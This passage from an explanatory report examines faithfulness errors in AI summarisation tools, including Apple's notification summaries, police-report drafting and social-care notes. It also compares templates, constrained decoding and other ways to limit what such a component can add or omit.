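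More reviewers wouldn't remove all the disagreement, because lawyers disagree about what a case holds even when they have read the whole opinion. If a court rules that an office must accept a late request from a claimant who was in hospital, one lawyer may read this as a rule about hospital stays and another as a rule about serious illness. The first lawyer would then consider a summary that gives the broader rule an overstatement, while the second would consider it accurate.

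Separate scores can at least show where the reviewers differ. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), annotators separately assess a summary's facts, its account of the judge's reasoning and the outcome. They could then record that GPT-4 Turbo's summary of the flag case had the right outcome but the wrong reasoning.

Omissions are hard to count when the documents are long, even if everyone agrees on the law. *Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) covers civil-rights lawsuits, one of which had 14 documents with a combined length of about five novels. An expert takes one to four hours to summarize one of its cases. Its checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date and the remedies sought, makes counting easier. By its automatic scores, models were more prone to omit key information than to invent it. But 78% of the experts' summaries also contained facts that weren't on the checklist, with an average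 of 6.8 such facts. A reviewer who used only the checklist would not notice if a model left those out.

Additions can take just as long to confirm. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) includes an example from a summary of a deposition, a witness's sworn testimony before trial. The summary values a life insurance policy at $10 million. The testimony supports the amount but doesn't specify life insurance. To confirm that it doesn't, a reviewer might have to search the whole transcript. The nine transcripts in the paper's collection average about 3,760 lines.

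Researchers can test a summary's readers instead of listing every fact it omits. In *Law or Flaw*, Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026) randomly assigned criminal justice undergraduates to read either an excerpt from a real decision or an AI summary of it, then asked both groups the same questions. Students with the summary couldn't answer them correctly or fully. Any summary loses some detail, and no group read a summary written by a person, so the result doesn't show how much of the loss the model caused. The method would suit the benefit letter better, since its reader should be able to recover all six fields.

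## Errors recorded in products and public services

Most of the clinicians and lawyers in these reviews had the source and knew they were looking for errors. Someone who glances at a phone alert, or reads a police report about themselves, usually has only the output. Incidents in working products show who notices a change in content, how long that takes and how the operator responds, but they are a poor guide to how often models make such changes.

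### Apple's notification summaries

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for iPhones, iPads and Macs, condenses several waiting alerts from one app into a single line, which is meant only to restate what the app sent. It launched in the UK in December 2024, and within a week the BBC had complained to Apple about a false headline that appeared under the BBC's name. The BBC's report on the complaint also described an earlier false alert from the *New York Times* app, though the BBC couldn't verify the screenshot of it. The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* describes two more false alerts on a single day in January 2025.

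| App | The real news | Apple's summary |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu's arrest | "Netanyahu arrested" |
| BBC News | Luigi Mangione was under arrest, accused of murdering an insurance executive | "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" |
| BBC News | Luke Littler had won his semi-final at the darts world championship | "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" |
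| BBC Sport | A story, apparently, about the gay Brazilian tennis player Joao Lucas Reis da Silva | "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" |

News alerts are already so short that nearly every word matters. Dropping "semi-final" or "warrant" turns an alert into a report of an event that hasn't happened. In the Nadal alert, the model kept the original player's nationality but replaced his name with that of Nadal, who is Spanish. The other items in the two BBC News summaries were accurate, which probably made the false ones easier to believe.

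Editors couldn't catch these errors beforehand because they had no way to preview the summaries. The software combines whichever alerts are waiting on a particular device, so the BBC thinks most people's summaries are unique. The errors became public through screenshots. A journalist at ProPublica, an investigative news site, drew attention to the Netanyahu alert, and the *Washington Post*'s technology columnist reported a later error in a summary of that paper's own news. Users could also report errors to Apple, but Apple hasn't disclosed how many did.

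Apple didn't answer the BBC's December complaint until January, when it promised an update to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics thought this was inadequate. About eight weeks after the Netanyahu alert, Apple switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reports that Apple kept the summaries for other apps but put them in italics and added a warning that they could contain errors.

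Apple restored notification summaries for news apps in July 2025, in a test version of iOS 26. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that users choose which categories of app to summarise, and that each news summary appears in italics with the label "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". Apple also said it had improved the summaries. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quotes the red warning shown to anyone who switches them on for news: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information."

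The label corrects a fault in the old summaries, which looked as if the publisher had written them. The warning is less useful, because a reader who takes it seriously has to go back to the original alerts, which the summary was meant to save them from doing.

*On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, provides the one outside measurement of the model behind the feature. AI Forensics gave the model invented texts to summarise, many of them deliberately ambiguous. The model invented an association in 15% of 900 social scenarios (about 135), and 72% of these associations followed a stereotype. In another test, where a pronoun could refer to people in different professions, the model assigned it to one of them in 77% of 70,000 summaries. Under the strict requirement for the benefit letter, each of those guesses is an addition, even if it is correct.

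The researchers also found that, in summaries of 200 invented news stories, the model mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time if the character was white and over 80% of the time if the character was Hispanic or Asian. A reader couldn't notice this pattern from a single summary.

These rates don't carry over to real alerts. AppleInsider points out that AI Forensics calls its own scenarios synthetic, and that ordinary messages may rarely contain such ambiguous pronouns. The researchers also reached the model through Apple's interface for app developers, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, so their instructions may have differed from the ones Apple uses for notifications. But the model's small size, about three billion parameters, doesn't fully explain the result, because Google's Gemma3-1B, a third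 as large, invented associations in only 6% of the same scenarios.

In 2026, Apple announced a replacement for this model. Apple's graders preferred the new model's answers on 45.6% of general text prompts and the old model's on 23.3%. The announcement includes test results for voices and dictation but none for notification summaries, so it is unclear whether the summaries became more faithful.

### Police reports from body-camera audio

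Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's camera into the narrative section of a police report, so it has to select and describe as well as restate. It uses a version of ChatGPT, and the officer is responsible for correcting mistakes, looking for bias and adding context, according to beSpacific's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*.

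Techdirt's *axon* page, a collection of posts from a blog hostile to the company, repeats a report of the best-known error, in which a report-writing AI in Heber City, Utah, wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. No prosecutor would act on that sentence, but an officer at the end of a shift could much more easily approve a draft in which "he might have had a knife" had become "he had a knife" (an invented example). A vendor can't simply rule out such changes by choosing cautious settings, since greedy decoding increased certainty shifts in Belem and colleagues' tests.

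Nobody outside Axon can easily find out how common the subtler errors in Draft One's text are. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that campaigns against the product, studied Axon's manuals, along with police reports, emails, purchasing documents and software settings that it had obtained under public-records laws. In July 2025, EFF reported that readers often can't tell which parts of a report came from the AI and which from the officer. According to its press release, this is because the officer copies the text and pastes it into the report, and Draft One saves neither its draft nor any edited version.

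Axon chose not to keep the software's drafts. In *Cops’ favorite AI tool*, one of the company's managers explains that keeping them would "create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors. This reasoning has some merit, since an officer who types a report doesn't usually keep every version either, but with a typed report it is at least clear who wrote each sentence. If a Draft One report is wrong, the recording may prove the error, but it can't show whether the software or the officer introduced it. An officer could blame the software for a false statement, truthfully or not, and the department would have no draft to check.

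Taylor and colleagues counted how many of a medical scribe's drafts doctors left unchanged. A police department that uses Draft One can't calculate the same figure from its own files, because the drafts are missing. Axon may know more, because it analyses Draft One transcripts from agencies in one of its programmes. In an FAQ for those agencies, Axon (2025) states that it keeps the de-identified insights indefinitely, even if an agency later withdraws.

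Axon promotes the product as a way to save time. Its website promises to halve the time that officers spend on reports, and its chief executive, Rick Smith, has suggested that the software could free up 25% of an officer's time. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, rejected it after a three-month trial because the AI reports didn't save time, according to the headline of Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). One trial doesn't establish whether the product saves time elsewhere, but checking a draft properly also takes time, so the officers who save the most time may be those who check their drafts least.

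Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) says there is no sign that the reports are any better. Short-staffed departments were still considering the software in October 2026, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). Rules on telling the public have varied, and when EFF published its findings, some departments didn't require officers to disclose that they had used AI.

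### Answers about the news

An assistant that answers a question about the news has to find articles, restate them and attribute each claim to the right publisher. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested all three tasks at once. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

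The EBU-BBC report found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI-generated answers. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* lists the main types as serious sourcing problems, in 31% of answers, and major errors of accuracy, in 20%. These figures total 51%, so at least 6% of answers had both. Counting minor faults, 81% had some problem, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals.

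None of these figures measures how often assistants rephrase unfaithfully. The accuracy errors include outdated information, which an assistant could give by perfectly restating last year's article. An assistant may also restate a claim faithfully but source it badly. The EBU and BBC write that the sourcing problem that worries publishers most is an incorrect claim attributed to a publisher that never made it. This harms the publisher in much the same way as the false summary "Luigi Mangione shoots himself".

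The averages include a very poor result for Gemini, which had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, while every other assistant was below 25%. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, about 17% of the other three assistants' answers had a significant sourcing problem, and about 35% had a significant problem of any kind. A gap that wide suggests a fault in how Google's product handled citations, more than a general weakness of language models.

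The judges worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for readers, so they had reason to be strict. But they knew the stories, and few other people could have checked answers in 14 languages against local reporting. The method also showed improvement over time. In the BBC's first study, from February 2025, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems, and the comparable figure in the later study was 37%. All the assistants now have newer models than those tested.

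The broadcasters can't fix the assistants. They published a toolkit on better answers and media literacy, and they are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. EBU (2025) also proposes repeating the study on a rolling basis, which would suit products that change often.

The *New York Times* printed an AI-written summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a direct quotation, though he had never used those words. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, includes the case in a running list of such mistakes. The summary may have been a fair account of his views, but presenting it as a quotation made it false. A benefits office runs a similar risk if a caseworker later quotes the letter as though it were the decision record.

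### Social-care records

British social workers record their meetings with the people they support, and software transcribes the conversations and writes the case notes that serve as the official record. By early 2026, 85 local authorities were using such tools, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a British charity's briefing that draws on a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Some official records had contained false warnings that a person was thinking of suicide.

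That error is more dangerous than a wrong headline because other people act on the record. A colleague who has never met the person may read the note months later and plan the person's care around it. The error is also harder to notice than an invented frog, because the sentence would look normal in a social-care file.

The councils' main safeguard is to require social workers to check the text. Newcastle City Council, which uses Magic Notes every day in adult social care, requires staff to review the transcript and correct the text before they paste it into the case system. This is better than checking from memory, but the software also produces the transcript, so comparing the note with it won't reveal a transcription error.

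The Ada Lovelace Institute found that social workers take full responsibility for the tools but differ significantly on how reliable the tools are and what a human check involves (reproduced in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*). *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, from the British Association of Social Workers (BASW), reports that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for errors in the notes. BASW naturally takes the workers' side, but the complaint seems fair, since the employer buys the tool and benefits from the time saved while the worker is held responsible for what it writes.

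Councils have measured the time saved by AI transcription tools more closely than the errors. The Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*, an account of one evaluation, reports that Magic Notes cut note-taking in staff supervision meetings by around 75%. It gives no error rate, but reports that poor audio and conversations with little detail led to inaccurate transcripts. It also reports that the tool works less well for people with low verbal skills or limited mental capacity. They are probably also among the least able to read their own file and object to it. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*.

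Social workers also make mistakes when they write up several visits from memory in the evening. No figures compare their notes with those the tools produce, so these errors don't prove that the old notes were better. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, writes for the Ada Lovelace Institute that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care, but she objects to using them without proper review, testing and regulation.

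### Why incidents can't be turned into a rate

Apart from the news study and the audit of Apple's model, these cases don't include the total number of outputs, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. A few screenshots in the press are compatible with very different rates. Apple Intelligence runs on hundreds of millions of devices. If 100 million of them each showed ten summaries a day, an error rate of one in a million would produce 1,000 false summaries every day, and a rate of one in a hundred would produce ten million.

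The errors that become news are also unrepresentative. People share a false alert about a celebrity because it is funny or shocking, and journalists notice errors about journalism. If a summary of a private message changed "I might come" to "coming", the mistake would embarrass the sender and recipient, but nobody else would hear about it. Typical errors may therefore be less striking than the recorded ones.

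Vendors can also replace a product's model, prompt or settings without notice or any visible change to the interface. An incident from January 2025 is therefore good evidence that the product could fail in that way at the time, but weak evidence about the product with the same name in December 2026, since updates can introduce new errors as well as remove old ones.

### Who finds the error, and when

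In an experiment, somebody compares every output with its source, usually before anyone relies on it. Apple's summaries could be checked only after publication, by readers who had no reason to check them. Police officers and social workers were present at the event and can check the text before it becomes official, but the tool is meant to save them time. Once they have approved a text, the next person able to spot an error may be a defendant or someone in care, who must first obtain the document and then persuade an institution that its record is wrong.

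Readers mostly catch errors that contradict something they already know. Darts fans, for example, knew that Littler hadn't played the final. All four false alerts about public figures added or altered facts in this way, and none was reported for leaving something out. But when doctors checked medical notes line by line for Asgari and colleagues, they found far more omissions than hallucinations. Omissions presumably occur in products too and go unreported because users see nothing wrong on the screen.

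The benefits office would see the same bias in its complaints. Claimants will write in when a letter says they'll be paid at an income of 1,600 and the money doesn't arrive, but they have no reason to write in when a letter leaves out the review. By the time an adviser or a relative tells them that reviews exist, the 30 days may be over.

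## Templates, constrained decoding and other limits on output

If the benefits office builds every refusal letter from fixed sentences, the sentence about the review is always included. Telling a model to keep that sentence only makes the model less likely to omit it, because letters without it still have some probability. To rule those letters out, the office has to limit what the model can output. The designs below range from a fixed template, which leaves the model no choice of output, to free text that a program checks before it is sent. Giving the model more freedom generally makes the letter more natural but allows more kinds of error.

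### Fixed templates and approved sentences

A template is fixed text with slots that ordinary code fills with values from the source. The office's template for this kind of refusal might be:

> We have refused your claim because your income, {income}, is below the minimum of {minimum}. This decision is provisional. A review is possible within {days} days.

Filling this template's slots with 1,450, 1,600 and 30 produces the stiff letter that met the strict requirement. A letter can still be wrong if someone drafts the template badly or the code picks the wrong one. Every letter of that kind will then have the same error, and staff can find it by reading one.

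A template system scored 100% for semantic accuracy on a collection of restaurant descriptions. In *How to Make Neural Natural Language Generation as Reliable as Templates*, Elder, O'Connor and Foster (2020) trained a neural system that also scored 100%, and argued that reliability matters more than variety in this task. Because its code copies the values, the template system would do equally well on restaurants outside the test, but the neural system might not.

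The office could also approve several versions of each sentence and let a model choose. The model would return only codes, such as "A2, S1, R1", and the software would look up the sentences:

> Your income, 1,450, is below the minimum of 1,600, so we have refused your claim. This decision is provisional. A review is possible within 30 days.

A model that only chooses among prewritten sentences can't add words of its own, but it could choose "This decision is final" when that conflicts with the record. Code can prevent this by first removing every such sentence. The remaining choices are all faithful, so picking one at random is as safe as letting the model choose. *Bootstrapping a User-Centered Task-Oriented Dialogue System* (2022) describes an assistant, TacoBot, that picks at random from paraphrases native speakers wrote in advance. A model is only worth using here if it can suit the wording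 to the reader, for example by choosing the plainest version for someone who has asked for plain language. If it also sees claimants' names, it might choose curter sentences for some groups than for others, which nobody could detect by comparing a single letter with its record.

### Exact quotation

A model can also be limited to copying passages from the source, and a program can confirm each quotation by searching for it. Applied to the benefit record, this gives something like:

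> Outcome: "refused". Reason: "income below the minimum". Status: "provisional". Review: "possible within 30 days".

Quotation is more useful for long sources, such as a judgment or a set of case notes, but passages can change meaning when quoted out of context. For example, if "refused" is quoted just before "within 30 days", readers will probably think the office took up to 30 days to refuse the claim.

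Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured how often this happens. Sixteen systems summarised 100 news articles by extracting sentences or parts of sentences. People checked the 1,600 summaries for five kinds of problem and found at least one in 30.3% of them.

| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A word such as "he" or "that" refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
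| Such a word refers to nothing clear | 15.4% |
| A passage connects falsely to its neighbour | 1.1% |
| A passage lacks the neighbour it needs | 10.7% |
| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% |

One article reported that more than 200 climbers had died trying to climb Mount Everest and described efforts to remove rubbish from the mountain. A summary placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", which made it read as if they had died cleaning the mountain. Only false references and false connections produce claims that the source doesn't support, so at most 5% of the summaries contained an unsupported claim of either kind. The other problems mostly leave readers unsure what is meant, which still matters in a letter about their income.

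The systems are older than today's chat models, which would probably select passages more sensibly. The system that copied the first three sentences of each article had the fewest problems, presumably because sentences copied together keep their context. An office could therefore require the model to quote whole paragraphs, whichever model it uses.

### Edits instead of new text

In an edit-based design, the model marks changes to an existing text. LaserTagger, which Malmi, Krause and colleagues (2019) describe in *Encode, Tag, Realize*, gives each token a tag to keep or delete it. The tag can also insert a phrase before the token, but only from a fixed list of 500. If the model starts from the template letter, it can delete the full stop after "provisional" and insert ", and":

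> We have refused your claim because your income, 1,450, is below the minimum of 1,600. This decision is provisional, and a review is possible within 30 days.

The model can't change 1,450 to 1,540 unless 1,540 is on the list. Malmi and colleagues report that it was virtually impossible for LaserTagger to invent words, and that it hallucinated less than a comparable model that wrote its output from scratch.

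Even so, a short list of allowed phrases leaves room for serious errors. For joining sentences, "because" was one of the 15 phrases that the training examples added most often. Adding it to the benefit letter could produce "This decision is provisional because a review is possible within 30 days", which invents a cause. Deletions can also change the meaning. In one error the paper reports, a postal service that "was in no way responsible" became one that "was responsible". Both LaserTagger and the ordinary model made errors of this kind. An office could remove "because" from the list and forbid the model to delete figures, negations or the word "provisional", but with enough of these rules the edited letter would barely differ from the template.

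Restricting edits also limits what the model can improve. The 500 phrases were enough to reproduce 85% of the training examples for joining sentences, but only 31% of those for splitting them. *Sound Natural* (2020) tested the same method for rephrasing messages in a dialogue system. The method was the best one when a message needed no rephrasing, but it also produced "did you I leave my sunglasses there".

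These edit models were trained for a single task, and today's general models write much better English. Editing instead of rewriting is still used, for example in Davineni's design for configuration files.

### Prose around slots

A model can write the sentences itself and leave the values to code. In SymGen, which Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, the model receives the data and writes text that contains references to its fields. A program then replaces each reference with the value. For the benefit record, the model might write:

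> Unfortunately, you failed to reach the minimum of {minimum} with your income of {income}. Don't worry: this decision is only {status}, and a review is {review}.

Code would fill all four slots correctly, but the letter would still be bad. "You failed" blames the claimant, while "Don't worry" and "only" suggest the office will probably change its mind. The letter also doesn't state that the office has refused the claim. A program could catch this omission by requiring a slot for every field, but it wouldn't detect the blame or the reassurance. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the text around correct references may be wrong.

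In 20 summaries of basketball games, more than 99.5% of the references pointed to the right field, with either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Linking the numbers in a finished summary to fields with matching values was right less than half the time. Some references pointed to a field that didn't exist, so the program printed "undefined". This affected 4% of the texts in one test, but software can easily detect the failure and reject the text.

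In a test on obituaries of famous scientists, slots made little difference to how well the whole text conveyed the data, even though code had copied the values. The researchers altered some of the facts because slots might be expected to help most when a source contradicts what the model learned in training. GPT-3.5 then answered questions from the finished obituaries, and its answers matched the data 71.8% of the time with slots and 69.1% without. When the prompt included two examples, the figures were 78.6% with slots and 79.3% without.

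Sixty people looking for errors in game summaries took 20% less time when they could hover over a number to see where it came from, but they were no better at finding the errors. The planted errors were all wrong values, so the study doesn't show whether people read the surrounding words less carefully once they trust the numbers.

### Free text with a check

The last design lets the model write the whole letter, and a program or person decides whether to send it:

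> We can't pay this benefit at the moment, because your income is 1,450 and the minimum is 1,600. This isn't our final decision, and a review is possible within 30 days.

This is the most natural version so far, and all the figures are right. But "at the moment" suggests that the office may pay later, and the record doesn't support that. The claimant's protection depends on whether the check catches such phrases and on what happens when it does.

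The safest response is to fall back on a text that the model didn't write. For the benefits office, the obvious choice is the template letter. *POaaS* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses such a fallback when tidying users' prompts before a small model answers them. The software discards a rewrite that is too long, differs too much from the original, or loses numbers, names or quotations. If no rewrite passes, it uses the original prompt. It also leaves prompts alone if they are already clear, since any rewrite could do harm. The limit on differences compares wording, so swapping "provisional" for "final" might well pass it, and the software therefore also uses a second model to reject unfaithful edits.

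Giving the model full sentences to rephrase, instead of raw data, can also help. In *Template Guided Text Generation for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Kale and Rastogi, 2020), code turned each piece of data into a plain sentence, and a small model rewrote the sentences as one reply. For one flight, the code's sentences included "It is a direct flight" and "The ticket costs $78", which the model combined into "It's a direct flight and costs $78." When the same kind of model received the data as bare labels, it wrote that the flight "is not stop".

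When the model worked from template sentences, 0.4% of its replies had a missing or wrong value, compared with 1.0% when it worked from bare labels. Raters also found the template-based replies slightly more natural than replies written by people. However, the error measure looks only for exact values, so it can't check yes-or-no fields, such as whether a flight is direct, or detect anything the model adds around the values. One of the human-written replies calls a Greek restaurant "nice", although the data contain only its name and cuisine. A model trained on such replies could learn to add praise without raising its error rate.

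### What the designs cost

| Design | Fluency | Coverage | Other languages | Upkeep | Additions still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Stiff | Cases that staff foresaw | One translation per template | Every change in the rules | None beyond the approved text |
| Choice of approved sentences | Stiff, with some variety | Cases that staff foresaw | Several translations per sentence | Several versions of everything | Sentences that don't apply, unless code removes them |
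| Exact quotation | Choppy | Whatever the source words express | Only the language of the source | Little | False connections between passages |
| Edits from a list | Good for small changes | Small changes only | Harder where word endings vary | The phrase list and protected words | Invented causes, lost negations |
| Prose around slots | Good | Any case the fields describe | Inserted words may not fit the grammar | Field names and tests | Blame, reassurance, advice |
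| Free text with a check | Best | Almost any case | Any that both model and check handle well | The check, after each change of model | Whatever the check misses |

Upkeep depends heavily on how the office divides its templates. Suppose a refusal can be based on any combination of eight reasons, and can be provisional or final and open to review or not. Whole-letter templates would require 1,020 letters, because each of the 255 combinations of reasons needs a version for each of the four combinations of status and review. Writing one sentence for each reason, status and review option takes only 12 sentences, but a letter assembled from them reads like a list. Kale and Rastogi's method uses a model to smooth out this kind of text.

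The developers of one template-based approach estimated that most services would need about 15 to 30 templates. *SynthDST* (2024) puts that approach's total at more than 200 and describes a system that needs templates for only 22 kinds of message. This system treats the topic as another slot, so the same sentence pattern works for restaurants and trains. That suits booking conversations better than legal decisions, where each reason may need its own careful wording.

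In other languages, filling a slot can make a sentence ungrammatical. If a French template inserts the stored word "refusé" after "Votre demande est", the ending is wrong, because "demande" is feminine and needs "refusée". The office can avoid this by using fields like the outcome to select whole sentences, and keeping slots for numbers and dates. Edit models have a similar problem, and Malmi and colleagues expected that languages with more word endings than English would need extra software to correct the endings.

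### How constrained decoding works

When a model has to answer with a sentence code, a field name or an edit tag, it could instead return something that isn't on the list. Constrained decoding prevents this by ruling out, at each step, every token that would break a given grammar or list. A grammar here is a set of rules that defines which sequences of tokens are valid. The procedure is a loop:

1. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, as usual.
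2. The software works out which tokens the grammar allows after the text so far.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It draws the next token, adds it to the text and returns to the first step.

If p(i) is the model's probability for token i and Z is the sum of p over the allowed tokens, the new probability is

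p′(i) = p(i) / Z if the token is allowed, and 0 otherwise.

One grammar for the sentence about the review requires "A review is", then "possible" or "available", then "within", any whole number, and "days". The table shows four tokens with invented probabilities.

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | Allowed | Z | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A review is | possible 0.90, available 0.07, scheduled 0.02, others 0.01 | possible, available | 0.97 | possible 0.93, available 0.07 |
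| … possible | within 0.60, if 0.30, full stop 0.10 | within | 0.60 | within 1 |
| … within | 30 0.95, 14 0.03, 28 0.01, thirty 0.01 | any whole number | 0.99 | 30 0.96, 14 0.03, 28 0.01 |
| … 30 | days 0.97, working 0.02, calendar 0.01 | days | 0.97 | days 1 |

An instruction could only make "scheduled" less likely, but with this grammar it is impossible.

### Valid form, wrong value

The grammar accepts any whole number, however, so about 4% of the sentences in this example would fit the grammar but give the wrong deadline. The office can prevent this by generating a new grammar for each letter, one that accepts only the number in the record. The probability of 30 is then 1, and the sentence is a template in which the model chooses between "possible" and "available".

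Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, distinguish format constraints, such as requiring a number, from validity constraints, which exclude values that can't be right. They show that if the prompt and any prior reasoning stay the same, masking changes the probability of a complete valid output Y to

P′(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where Z₁ to Z_T are the sums at each step. No Z exceeds 1, so masking never makes a correct output less likely, as long as the grammar allows it. In the worked example, the probability of "possible within 30 days" rises from 50% to 89%. But the same formula applies to wrong outputs, and "possible within 14 days" rises from 1.6% to 2.8%.

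The grammar must allow the correct output, a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose another claimant's record rules out a review, and after "A review is" the model gives "not" a probability of 0.98, "possible" 0.015 and "available" 0.003. If whoever wrote the grammar forgot "not", masking removes it, and the model has to write a letter offering a review that doesn't exist. Without the constraint, the model would almost certainly have written the truth. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) similarly argues that constraints on small models help when they remove syntax errors, and do harm when they turn a visible formatting failure into a valid but wrong decision.

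Required fields can also make a model add content. A grammar that requires all six fields prevents the model from leaving one out. But if it also requires the date on which the 30 days begin, and the record has no such date, the model has to make one up. Allowing "unknown" as a value avoids this, as in some of the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues tested.

Tests confirm that a model can follow a required format and still give wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on answering questions about supplied texts in JSON, a common format for labelled data. Each answer had to follow a schema, which specifies the fields and the type of value each may hold. On 5,000 text questions, GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values were right, and fewer than half of its answers had every value right.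 In a separate task, a meeting transcript gave a product's target age as 15 to 35, and a model entered "25 to 35".

The models would do better at filling in a letter than the 82.5% figure suggests. Many questions required combining facts from different paragraphs, and the benchmark marked "United States" wrong where the answer was "American". JigsawStack, the company that made the benchmark, also ranks its own model in it. But the gap between valid and correct output is too large for these problems to explain fully.

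Enforcing the schema hardly narrowed the gap. On 115 meeting transcripts, it changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 points for the three models tested. It didn't guarantee the form either. GPT-5.4's answers followed the schema 86.9% of the time without enforcement and 80.8% with it, and Singh and colleagues don't explain why. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) cites tests of six constrained-decoding tools on ten thousand real schemas, in which support for schema features varied substantially. The algorithm's guarantee therefore holds only if the software applies every rule in the grammar, so an office should still validate the finished output.

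More specific grammars help. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), models produced the required JSON more often with a general JSON grammar than with none, and most often with a grammar built from each task's schema.

### Do format limits make models worse?

Some researchers think that constraints also reduce the quality of a model's answers. The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. Stricter formats generally reduced performance more. One cause was the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, so it couldn't use the reasoning to reach the answer. On classification tasks, where the model only has to pick a label, JSON mode did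 about as well as unrestricted answers and sometimes better.

In November 2024, .txt, a company that sells software for structured output, published Kurt's reply, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt pointed out that the original study had used different prompts for the two conditions. One of the JSON prompts told the model to use "the tool" without describing any tool or mentioning JSON. When Kurt reran three tasks with Llama 3 8B and better prompts, structured output scored 1 to 4 points higher than free text. The criticism of the prompts is convincing, but the gains are too small to show that structure helps, since 4 points on the letter puzzle is six of 150 questions.

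Newer tests still give conflicting results. Nguyen and colleagues compared constrained and unconstrained decoding in open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using the same prompt and format for both. Constrained decoding generally did as well or better. The gains were largest when the grammar included information about the answer, such as that it had exactly four letters. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the losses in earlier tests mainly to asking the model to reason inside JSON.

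*Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) reports the opposite cause. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by −5.7 to +3.4 points, while enforcing the grammar lowered it by 1.2 points on Qwen3 8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. An early result for Qwen was far worse because the test cut off the model's reasoning before it finished.

These results may be compatible. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the reasoning stays the same, but a grammar that covers the whole response can change or prevent the reasoning. Software also affects the results. In *The Constraint Tax*, one small model's accuracy changed when it ran on a different serving engine. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in *Thinking Before Constraining*, which is to let the model reason freely until it produces a certain token and apply the grammar only after that.

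The dispute matters less for the benefit letter, where the rules have already settled the decision and the model only has to put it into words, than for a task such as a summary, where the model also has to select what to include. In either case, the office should test its own model with the grammar switched on and off, because the loss was 25 points on one model and 1 on another.

### Limiting what the model sees

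The office can also restrict the input by giving the model nothing but a typed record, in which each field holds only a number, a date or a value from a fixed list. The model then can't repeat a remark from the caseworker's notes or mention the claimant's recent divorce in an explanation.

Typed input also protects against instructions hidden in the source. A model receives its instructions and source as one text, and can follow part of the source as if it were an instruction. A claimant's letter could therefore influence how the model describes the decision, whether or not the claimant meant it to. A field that can hold only "provisional" or "final" cannot contain an instruction. Names and addresses are harder to restrict, so code should insert them after the model has finished.

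Giving a model less input doesn't necessarily make it add less content. Most of the models that Tamber and colleagues tested were less faithful to data fields than to articles, and a model can fill the gaps between fields with praise, blame or advice. Typed input therefore works best with a design that also limits the output.

Creating the typed record takes work, some of which the office should have done already. "Possible within 30 days" has to become a yes-or-no field, a number and a starting date, so the office must decide when the 30 days begin. The letter will omit anything that has no field in the record, such as a caseworker's promise to accept a late document from one claimant, even if the model rephrases the record faithfully.

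The office could go further and withhold the claimant's figures from the model. To write "your income, {income}, is below the minimum of {minimum}", the model needs only the outcome, the reason and the names of the slots. The same sentence can then serve everyone refused for that reason, so the model can draft it once in each language the office uses. Staff can remove the blame and the false reassurance before any claimant sees it, and code can then send all 50,000 letters without calling the model.

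## How to check that a component only rephrases

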